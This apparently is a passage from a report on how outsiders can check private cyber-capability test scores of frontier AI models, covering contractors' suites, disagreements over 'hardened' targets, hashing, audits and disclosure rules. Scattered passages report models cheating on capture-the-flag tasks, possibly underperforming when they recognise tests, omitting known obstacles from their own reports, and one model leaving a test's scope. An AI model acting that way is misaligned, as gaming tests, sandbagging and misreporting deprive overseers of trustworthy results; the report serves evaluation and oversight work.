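Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler check that didn't need the whole transcript, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags that followed a real attack and 29.0% of those without support, so it was no better than guessing. The same command can be part of careful analysis or reveal a flag left in the open, depending on what came before it. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because AISI found in its own study that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

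The check therefore requires the full transcripts, and for a private suite only the tester, and sometimes the developer, has them. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool for following a model's work through a transcript, but outsiders can use it only on transcripts they already have. AISI can't publish its own transcripts without revealing the tasks.

The tester's record may be incomplete. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of its analysis of whether models reason about cheating before they do it. A complete set of transcripts can also be too large to search reliably. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed a set of runs that had internet access. It found those runs, which included the fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

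## Contractors' private suites and whether separate suites agree

A tester can check a private score without seeing the tasks by running the same model on a different private suite. If both suites lead to the same conclusion, a hidden fault in one of them is less likely to explain it. This works only if the suites are really separate, but one contractor, Irregular, has written cyber tasks for several of the main testers.

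### One supplier for competing developers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has supplied tasks to Google DeepMind and AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic use its suites. Irregular keeps the tasks private and shares only aggregate results, partly so that the tasks stay out of training data.

Irregular's suite of narrow tasks, the Atomic Challenges, covers three domains: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion (getting past security tools). In CyScenarioBench, which tests longer operations, a model must also plan and recover from its own failures. When Irregular introduced these longer tests, no model it had tried could solve any of them.

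Results on the Atomic Challenges have helped corroborate the upward trend on Cybench, a public benchmark. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models' success rate on the hard tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. On Cybench, most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and the best reached 82% in November 2025. Published write-ups could have inflated the Cybench scores, but they are much less likely to explain the rise on Irregular's unpublished tasks. The two trends match only in direction, though. Irregular tested different models at different dates, and it attributes part of the rise to better scaffolds.

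### How Irregular rates difficulty

The author of a task with a planted flaw knows the way in and can judge how hard it is to find. Irregular rates its hard Atomic Challenges with a framework it calls SOLVE. In FrontierCyber, the targets are real software and devices and nobody knows the way in, so Irregular has to predict the difficulty before any model runs. It considers the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the code, how many flaws they have found, what access the model starts with and how many steps an attack will probably need. For a phone, it starts from the rating of the closest software, such as the browser, and adjusts it for the route in, the goal and the device's settings. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

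After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with the attacks the models found, including unfinished ones. On some phones, it installs an app with an unusual name. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the reasoning of a model that controls only the browser, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. Irregular records this as partial progress even if the attack never reaches its goal.

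Difficulty also changes over time as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new techniques. Irregular therefore freezes each version of the suite as a snapshot and compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Irregular ran all three suites on GPT-6 Astra before its release and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table adds two details from OpenAI's system card, the number of Elite challenges and the number of scenarios that Sol solved.

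| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
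| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The predicted difficulty bands don't match the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but on a well-calibrated scale both models should have done clearly worse as the challenges got harder. Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction may be wrong and relies on the whole suite instead. Astra's 39% on the Hard band is therefore less informative than its total of 86 against 34.

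The score of zero on the seven Elite challenges is weak evidence of a limit on capability. A model with a 20% chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven with probability 0.8^7, or about 21%.

CyScenarioBench went from unsolved to nearly saturated in roughly a year, at least if one success is enough to count a scenario as solved. Astra's average success rate is 59%, so it still fails often.

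Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Because it succeeded every time in the other two domains, both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. Evasion is also the only domain where Astra barely improved on Sol. AISI's best-known ranges could not have revealed this weakness, since nobody in them responds to alarms. A second suite can be valuable even when it doesn't confirm the first, because it may test something the first left out.

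### Irregular's tasks in the Beam report

Reflection, another AI developer, used 50 of Irregular's tasks to test Beam, its first open-weight model. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 40 Atomic Challenges and 10 tasks from CyScenarioBench. Reflection ran them in Mirror, its own scaffold, with a limit of 1,000 commands per challenge.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by Beam | Range across the tested models |
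|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half | About half to two thirds |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number | 1 to 6 |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | One model solved it |

The two strongest models each solved 31 of the 50 tasks, and the weakest solved six. Reflection describes Beam as reliable on routine tasks, but Beam failed 5 of 14 easy tasks, when most of the other models solved nearly all of them. Strangely, it did comparatively well on hard ones. Mirror, which Reflection had not tuned for hacking, may partly explain this pattern. Reflection had also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, so some failures might be refusals, but Reflection doesn't list this possibility among the test's limits.

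Reflection argues that because Irregular has never released the tasks, memorisation can't explain strong results. Memorisation is unlikely for a company's first model, but the argument will be weaker for Reflection's next model because Reflection ran the tests itself and may have kept the logs.

### Comparing developers through a shared supplier

Irregular supplies tests to several developers, but the scores in their reports are hard to compare. The Astra and Beam results each include ten CyScenarioBench scenarios. Astra solved nine, while Reflection reports that Beam left most of its ten unsolved. Astra is almost certainly better at hacking, but the scores aren't a reliable measure of the gap because the scaffolds differed, Irregular may have given Astra more attempts, and the ten scenarios may not be the same ones.

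The Atomic results are even less comparable, because Astra was tested on 22 challenges and Beam on 40. Difficulty labels aren't comparable between suites either. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in Google's set, and Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges in FrontierCyber. These scores don't show that Gemini is better at hacking, because the Google tasks have known solutions, while the FrontierCyber challenges are attacks on real systems.

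For a fair comparison, one tester would need to run every developer's model on the same snapshot, at the same time, with the same scaffold and token budget. Irregular is well placed to do this and has already run FrontierCyber on models from several families. But when it introduced the suite, it reported only the general trend that each generation did measurably better than the one before.

### Three testers and the word "hardened"

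OpenAI's Critical rating requires success against hardened systems or targets, and OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". According to Constantin, AISI said in December that its Zero Energy results supported the rating.

OpenAI included Irregular's finding in the system card, so it evidently saw no contradiction. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each tester attacked and how much effort it allowed.

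| Tester | What was hardened | Main conditions | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A browser and an operating-system kernel | Source code, web access, up to 64 subagents; 41 hours for the browser | Broke into both |
| Irregular | "Fully hardened" targets, which it doesn't define | No public internet access | No success |
| AISI | A simulated company network | A foothold inside, no active defenders, some protections off | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |

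The difference between the suites is clearest in the browser tests. In Irregular's test, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Irregular notes that a complete attack would also need a way out of the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox. The two results conflict only if Irregular also tested Astra with the sandbox on and Astra failed. Even then, Irregular may have allowed less effort than OpenAI did.

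The word "fully" also matters in Irregular's wording. Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. It also took control of the server process in what was then the latest release of a widely used database. Irregular evidently doesn't count either success as an attack on a fully hardened target, though many people would call a modern phone hardened. Its reason may be that an important defence was missing or that the attack gained only limited control.

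The remaining disagreement concerns the word "many" in the zero-day part of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI described two successes. Irregular tried a much wider range of targets and saw no success against the best-defended ones. This result counts against a strict reading of "many", although a larger budget might have changed it. Irregular could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many of its targets were fully hardened and how long Astra spent on them.

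The test in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) is relevant to the whole-attack condition, so it doesn't settle Irregular's doubts about the zero-day condition. But either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so the rating was better supported in December than when OpenAI made it.

### Two governments and Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST released it as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

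*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models, which the assessment did not name. These are probably scores on ExploitBench, the benchmark shown in NIST's chart. A Russian news report, *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика* (Antipov, 2026), leads with another result, 17 out of 32. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps, so the model probably got as far as step 17. If 17 is an average, Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in AISI's April results, and worse than Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22.

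The assessment is a joint report by two governments, not two separate tests that reached the same answer. If US models were trained on more write-ups of the old browser flaws in ExploitBench, part of the 44-point gap would be due to memorization, and a second government's involvement wouldn't correct for that. The range result is a better check on the ExploitBench score than the second government's endorsement, because the range is private and tests different skills. Both results put Kimi K3 behind the strongest US models.

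Reflection lists Kimi K3 among open-weight models, so outsiders with enough computing power can rerun ExploitBench on it without Moonshot's cooperation. To repeat the comparison exactly, they would also need to know which US models the institutes used.

The July scores don't apply to the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced that model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot also planned to release the model's weights, so a full test would include retraining it to hack, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

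### How suites can share errors

Averaging several suites reduces the errors that are peculiar to each one, but not the errors they have in common. Let s be the typical size of the shared error, e the typical size of each suite's own error, and n the number of suites. If the suites' own errors are independent, the typical error of the average is

√(s² + e²/n)

If the error shared by all suites (s) is 6 points and the error specific to each suite (e) is 8 points, a single suite is typically off by 10 points and the average of four suites by about 7. Adding more suites never brings the typical error below 6 points. Nobody has measured s for cyber suites, but there are several reasons to think it isn't zero.

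Test suites from different organisations may not be independent if they share suppliers. If Irregular tends to overlook some kind of attack, the tasks it writes for Google, OpenAI and AISI may all omit it. SpecterOps, which built AISI's ranges, offers ranges to AI developers as well as governments, including dozens of ready-made scenarios based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. A model trained on one of those ranges might do better on AISI's ranges, though there is no public evidence that a developer has trained a model this way.

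Testers of closed models also depend on the developer for access. Before release, AISI and Irregular could test only the versions of Astra that OpenAI gave them. If a developer supplied a weak version, or if a model deliberately underperformed whenever it recognised a test, several suites could produce scores that were too low. Agreement among testers that a model can't do something is therefore weaker evidence than agreement that it can.

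### Agreement on strength but not on danger

OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all found Astra stronger than Sol, but the size of its lead depends on the test. Astra's success rate was about the same as Sol's on evasion, 2.2 times as high on CyScenarioBench, 2.5 times as high on FrontierCyber and ten times as high on OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. Sol never succeeded on AISI's range, so no ratio can be calculated there. It is fairly easy for suites to agree on which model is stronger when one is much better at long technical work, even if some of the suites are poor measures of real attacks.

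A model's risk rating also depends on what the developer compares it with. OpenAI asks whether a model can do certain things to hardened targets. Reflection asks how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with other available models, and it rated Beam "Limited" because Beam was no more dangerous than comparable open-weight models. Under Reflection's definition, a model as capable as Astra might also be rated Limited if equally capable open models were already available. The same score on the same Irregular tasks could therefore lead to a Critical rating at OpenAI and a Limited rating at Reflection, even if both companies interpreted their results correctly.

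### Who pays and who publishes

A contractor that relies on developers for business has a reason to please them, though it isn't obvious which test results would do so. A high hacking score can make a model look impressive, but it can also force the developer to delay the release.

| Test | Who supplied the tasks | Who ran it | Who published results | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Astra | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular and OpenAI | Not stated |
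| Reflection's test of Beam | Irregular | Reflection | Reflection | Probably Reflection, which calls Irregular a vendor |
| AISI's Zero Energy | AISI and SpecterOps | AISI | AISI | Probably the UK government |
| Joint test of Kimi K3 | A public benchmark and probably an AISI range | AISI and CAISI | NIST | Probably both governments |

Neither Irregular nor OpenAI says in its account of the Astra tests whether OpenAI could have stopped Irregular from publishing or asked for changes. Irregular's own post gives the results for each difficulty band, which OpenAI had left out of its summary. Irregular supplied tasks that Reflection ran itself, and also served as an outside evaluator before Beam's release. Agreement between the two sets of results would be a useful check on how Reflection ran its test, but a weaker check on Irregular's choice of tasks.

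## What outsiders can verify

Few readers will ever have two comparable private scores for the same model. To accept a single score as a reason for a safety verdict, they have to believe five things:

- The tasks exist, and the tester settled on them before seeing any results.
- The tasks are valid, and as hard as the tester says.
- The model had not seen them.
- The runs and the scoring were sound.
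- The verdict follows from the score.

A tester can be wrong about any one of these five claims while being right about the rest, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Whether the tasks were fixed in advance

A major tester is unlikely to fabricate a suite, because contractors, reviewers and many employees would have to keep quiet about it. A more realistic worry is that a tester will see the results before deciding which tasks, or whole tests, to report.

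Readers can catch some omissions by comparing reports. The GPT-6 Astra card leaves out OpenAI's internal cyber range, which readers can notice only because an earlier card described it. If a tester drops a test it has never mentioned, nobody outside will know. AISI writes that it has built a series of harder ranges since April, but its December report covers only Zero Energy, the hardest. AISI probably chose the hardest range because it was the most important one to report, but readers have no earlier plan to compare this choice with.

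Medical researchers deal with the same problem by registering a trial and its main measure of success before the trial starts. A public register of planned cyber tests could work the same way without describing the tasks.

### Whether the tasks are valid and hard

Private suites can contain broken tasks. OpenAI says in the Astra card that a review of OPQA, an older internal test of AI research skills, found some problems that were unsolvable under the test's conditions. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned this from the scores.

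A test's difficulty is easier to document without revealing its contents. The same card describes TroubleshootingBench, a private biology test of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures. PhD scientists wrote the questions from procedures they had used themselves, other experts reviewed them, and 12 more experts took the test. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative pass mark. Astra scored 48.4%, so readers can tell, without seeing any questions, that it beat most of the experts.

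The card has no human result for Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's private set of 22 hacking challenges, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra's ten successes are what a competent professional would manage in a month or more than any professional has managed. A full human baseline would be expensive because nearly all the flaws are zero-days, which the experts would have to discover themselves. But OpenAI could give a few experts a fixed number of hours on a few targets and publish how far they got.

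In its joint assessment with AISI, NIST puts The Last Ones at roughly 20 expert hours. This appears to be AISI's own estimate repeated rather than a second timing, so it would not confirm that estimate.

### Whether the model had seen them

Readers can check only the dates. Chrome's release notes are public, so anyone can confirm that enough serious V8 flaws appeared between June and August 2026 to fill OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench. Readers have to trust OpenAI about Astra's knowledge cutoff and what happened to the logs of earlier test runs.

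A fully unpublished suite has no publication dates for outsiders to look up. The tester could still check whether the model can complete each task's description from its first half, as with a canary string, and report the result. This would detect a task whose text the model had memorized, but not a solution method it remembered.

### Whether the runs and the scoring were sound

Here, outsiders depend almost entirely on what the tester noticed and chose to reveal. The Astra card states that "Irregular reported conducting evaluations in sandboxed environments without public internet access". OpenAI had good reason to attribute this claim to Irregular. By OpenAI's account, Irregular had told models in July that they were offline when they were not. Irregular may well have fixed the problem by the time it tested Astra, but readers have only the contractor's word, relayed by OpenAI.

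AISI's incident that month would have been just as hard to detect from outside, because the final scores would not have shown it. According to AISI, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. Testers who publish their mistakes deserve some extra trust, although they can publish only the mistakes they have found.

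Corrections are another useful sign. In the Astra card's public change log, OpenAI records that on 22 September, 19 days after the card came out, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI also discloses that a slight change to its ExploitBench scoring after the previous card raised scores a little. Without this note, a reader comparing the two cards would overestimate the progress between them.

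A tester can easily state how many runs are behind a result. In a chart of progress on The Last Ones, AISI explains that Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. The shaded bands run from the worst run to the best. Readers could mistake them for confidence intervals, which usually narrow as the tester adds runs, whereas a band from worst to best can widen but never narrow.

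A well-run test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These omissions are a particular problem when a transcript is too long to read and testers rely on the model's own summary. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time.

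### Whether the verdict follows

Readers can largely judge for themselves whether the claimed results meet the threshold, because the results and the threshold's definition are both public, but how well they can judge depends on how clear the definition is. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significant" leave developers to decide how much help to attackers is too much, and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

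Some companies have more concrete thresholds. One of Meta's is the end-to-end automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as one that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login. An outsider could compare Zero Energy with that description and find that it doesn't quite match, because the network was small and lacked the latest updates. Jackson and colleagues also list a threshold from Magic, an AI coding company, which a model reaches if it makes finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. That is hard to measure, but it is specific enough that people who disagree about whether a model has reached it would know what they disagree about.

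Jackson and colleagues want developers to go further and put their reasoning into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that they update as evidence comes in. They demonstrate the approach on phishing. A very small version with invented numbers shows how it could help with private scores. Suppose a reader gives a model a 30% chance of meeting a threshold before any tests. A successful break-in would appear 80% of the time if the model meets the threshold and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a reported success, the chance becomes

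(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the test was faulty, and that a faulty test would produce a success half the time whatever the model's ability. A success then has a probability of 65% if the model meets the threshold and 30% if it doesn't, and the result is

(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 48%

If the developer published the network, readers could enter their own level of trust and see whether the conclusion changes. The developer would still have to choose many of the probabilities by judgement, and readers could mistake precise-looking numbers for evidence that more is known than really is.

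The decision to release a model is harder for outsiders to check than the model's rating, because it also depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's full internal safeguards report informed the decision to launch Astra, but the company publishes only a summary, which leaves out details that could help attackers.

### A disclosure checklist

Readers can get a fair idea of how much to trust a private score if they have eight pieces of information: the number of tasks, where the tasks came from, the basis for their stated difficulty, the number of attempts, the budget per attempt, the error bars, any excluded runs, and at least one sample task. The table applies this checklist to the private tests in one report from each tester. The Google column uses the Gemini 3 Pro report because its verdict depended heavily on 13 unpublished tasks.

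| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | AISI, Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task count | 22 in Sandbox Bench; 20 in the rebuilt ExploitBench, given in a separate post | 50 crash categories in the Firefox test; no count for CTFs | 50, plus 13 end-to-end tasks | One range |
| Origin | Dates for the V8 flaws; Sandbox Bench software unnamed | Given for Firefox, not for CTFs | Google and an unnamed third party | AISI and SpecterOps |
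| Difficulty basis | No human baseline | None for CTFs | Difficulty bands, explained in a separate paper | Harder than The Last Ones, by an unknown amount |
| Attempts | Not stated for Sandbox Bench | Five per Firefox category | 10 to 200 per challenge | 12 and 11 completed runs for the Astra models |
| Budget | Not stated for Sandbox Bench | None for CTFs | Not stated | Median time and cost of solved runs |
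| Error bars | None in the text, but readers can estimate them for Sandbox Bench | None for CTFs | None for the 0 of 13 | Readers can calculate them from the counts |
| Excluded runs | Not stated | Five tasks left out of Cybench, a public set; none mentioned for CTFs | Not stated | One, after an infrastructure fault |
| Sample tasks | None from the private sets | No CTFs; the Firefox flaws are public | None | Goal and defences described, but not the files |

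AISI's reporting is strongest on how it conducted the runs, but its result comes from a single network. OpenAI's most important omission is the number of attempts at each Sandbox Bench target. Without that number, readers can't tell whether "ten of 22" reflects a fairly reliable attacker or a lucky one.

A company's disclosure can also get worse. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's mid-2025 card with a high level of detail on hacking, but readers can't tell from the Mythos Preview card how the newer model did on the old private CTFs.

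Even the number of tasks in a benchmark can be unclear. In its comparison of safety tests, the Future of Life Institute counts eight challenges in the skills benchmark that Google used for Gemini 2.5, but the paper that introduced the benchmark describes 50. The eight may be a subset of the 50, but outsiders can't confirm that.

Testers could publish most of this information without weakening security. An attacker can't use the number of attempts, the token budget or the list of excluded runs, and a model can't learn an answer from them. Only sample tasks, and sometimes the tasks' origin, involve a trade-off between openness and security. A tester could fill in every row and still have a poor test suite.

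### Sample tasks and retired suites

A sample task shows readers the suite's style, how realistic it is and how it is graded. OpenAI, for example, described a run in which Astra got full marks on ExploitBench by exploiting the wrong flaw. Readers learned more about the scoring rule from that description than they would have from a general warning.

Sample tasks are limited evidence of a suite's quality because the tester picks them. If 85 of 95 tasks are sound, the tester can easily find three good ones to publish. Choosing at random would fix this, but some of the chosen tasks might be too sensitive to release. The tester also has to remove every published task from the suite, so it can publish only a few.

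Testers can release a suite in full when they retire it. Outsiders can then look for broken tasks, time human experts on the suite and rerun any old models that are still available. After Google DeepMind released its 13 in-house challenges, for example, a user found a mistake in one of them. If a retired suite is well made, outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the same team's next one. But release comes too late to change the decisions that depended on the scores. Publishing OpenAI's retired CTF set would take little effort and would let outsiders judge the company's earlier work.

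### Published hashes

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A tester can therefore publish the hash of a suite before the test and keep the files secret. Once the tester releases the files, anyone can hash them and check that the strings match.

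If the suite includes public CTFs, outsiders could hash likely candidates and work out which ones the tester chose. The tester prevents this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and reveals the number later along with the file.

The tester can also reveal one task at a time. It hashes each of its 95 tasks, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one string is left, and publishes only that string. To prove later that a particular task was in the suite, it shows the task and at most seven of the other hashes. The remaining tasks stay secret.

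A match proves that the files existed when the tester published the hash and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the tasks were valid, that the model hadn't seen them, or that the tester used them in the runs it reported. A dishonest tester could publish hashes of ten suites and later mention only the one that gave the result it wanted. To rule that out, the tester would have to say in advance which suite it will use on which model and how it will score the runs.

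Cyber ranges are harder to hash than CTFs. A hash can cover the disk images and configuration files of a simulated network, but the machines keep changing once they are running. A hash also can't show whether the configuration was right, so hashing Zero Energy's files would not have revealed the router fault.

The Astra card's account of OpenAI's cyber tests includes no hash of the company's private test sets. In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of reports on unfixed flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, so that it could later prove it already had the reports. Those hashes don't cover Anthropic's test tasks. Irregular could easily publish hashes of FrontierCyber, because it already freezes each version of that suite.

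### An auditor who opens the tasks

An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can read the private tasks, try to solve them, and compare the transcripts with the scores. This is the most direct check on whether the tasks are valid. How much it proves depends on how many tasks the auditor examines and who chooses them.

Suppose that a suite has 95 tasks, that 10 of them are faulty, and that the auditor opens 20 at random. The chance that all 20 come from the 85 sound tasks is

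C(85,20) / C(95,20) ≈ 8%

The audit would therefore find at least one faulty task about 92% of the time if the auditor recognises every faulty task in the sample. Faults can be subtle, though, and if the auditor recognises only half of the faulty tasks, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 68%.

Small numbers of faults are much easier to miss. If only two tasks in the suite are faulty, an auditor who checks a sample of 20 will miss both about 62% of the time, even if they catch every fault in the tasks they check.

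A clean sample also leaves some doubt about the score. At 95% confidence, finding 20 sound tasks out of 20 rules out 12 or more faulty ones in the suite, but not 11. Suppose the tester reported that a model passed 76 of the 95 tasks, or 80%. If 11 tasks were faulty and the model passed them all only because of the faults, its score on the sound tasks would be 65 out of 84, or 77%. If the 11 were impossible and it failed them all, its score would be 76 out of 84, or 90%. The audit narrows the possible error, and in this example hidden faults could have lowered the model's score by more than they could have raised it.

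None of this works if the tester chooses the 20 tasks. The auditor could first have the tester publish a hash of the suite, and could then pick the sample using a number that neither of them controls, such as the result of a later public lottery.

Some inspections have taken place, but none of this kind. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy's design did not prevent the router fault. Such a review might not cover how someone later set up each device, so an auditor needs to examine the working system as well as the design.

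Anthropic examined transcripts from AISI's private test after Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope, and published its findings in October alongside an independent report. It examined one transcript in depth and then the other eight in which the model had left the scope. This shows that a tester and a developer can share detailed records of a private test. But Anthropic made the model, and it was studying why the model had misbehaved rather than whether the task measured hacking well. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face also began after something had gone wrong. A routine audit would cover randomly chosen tasks and transcripts, including those from runs that nobody suspects.

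### A second tester

An auditor checks the first team's work, while a second tester repeats it. If the second tester runs the same tasks on the same model and gets a similar score, the result probably doesn't depend on one team's scaffold or a mistake in its records. The score may still be wrong, because any faults in the tasks would affect both teams' results.

The closest thing to a rerun is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which used a cyber range called The Last Ones. NIST confirms that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative.

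AISI let a second government take part in a test of its private range, which makes errors more likely to be noticed. But the two institutes published one set of results and didn't say who ran which attempts. If each had run the range separately and published its own results, readers could compare them.

Developers have also begun to report outside tests more regularly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing in each of its assessments of hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. These sections give readers a second opinion, but an outside tester that brings its own tasks can't show whether the developer scored its private suite correctly.

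### Secure computing

A second tester may not want to hand its tasks to the developer, and the developer won't hand over the model's weights. In principle, they can run the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into.

The two sides first agree on a test program. The enclave's hardware produces a signed hash of the program it has loaded, which each side checks against the agreed version. The developer then sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted tasks, and both release their keys only to that program. The program runs the test, outputs the score and deletes everything else. This keeps the weights hidden from the tester and the tasks hidden from the developer.

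If the tester has also published a hash of its suite, the program can confirm that it used exactly those tasks. This would give outsiders good evidence of which program ran, which suite it used and what score it produced. But they would have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. They would also need a way to know that the model in the enclave was the one the company later released.

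OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this approach on a small scale with Anthropic and AISI, using stand-ins for the secret model and tests. Hacking tests are much more demanding and would have to run entirely inside protected hardware. The model needs tools and a target to attack, a range may have 20 or more machines, and a run can use 100 million tokens.

An enclave can protect both sides' secrets, but it makes the scoring harder to check, because somebody has to read the transcripts to find out whether the model cheated or the task was broken. The agreed program could include a second AI model that reads the transcripts and reports only the number of suspicious runs. That number would be only as reliable as the second model, and people could not examine the difficult cases themselves.

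### Secret scores and public ones

The argument against relying on secret tests is that outsiders cannot reproduce the results and must take the tester's word for them. Public tests improve because outsiders find their faults, as OpenZeppelin did with EVMbench, whereas only OpenAI was in a position to notice the unsolvable problems in OPQA. Developers also decide what their private results mean, and they have money at stake in the answer. A critic can reasonably say that a private test score should not be enough to clear a dangerous model.

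A counterargument is that public tests now reveal even less about the strongest models. In the joint assessment of July 2026, the most capable models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. By September, Astra had a perfect score under OpenAI's best-of-five scoring, perhaps partly through memorization, so the benchmark could no longer show further progress. Anyone with the right access can reproduce that score, but it reveals very little about what Astra could do to software that nobody has studied.

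This reply is right about the public benchmarks, but it doesn't make the private ones more trustworthy. However, a tester can use a public test to show that it works carefully. Kimi K3 is well suited to this because it is an open-weight model. If an outside team reran ExploitBench with the same settings and got about the same score as the institutes' 32%, readers would have some reason to trust the institutes' work on the private range, which the team can't rerun. If the team got 50%, readers should doubt the institutes' results on both tests.

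### What laws and codes require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with its evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

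METR's framework document keyed to the Code (METR, 2025) includes scientific standards for internal validity (the test measures what it should), external validity (the result applies outside the test) and reproducibility. The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive details from them.

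Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The law does not require outside testing, though developers must state how far they involved third-party evaluators. They can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

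Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but not requiring outside testing. AISI doesn't develop models, so none of these duties applies to its reports.
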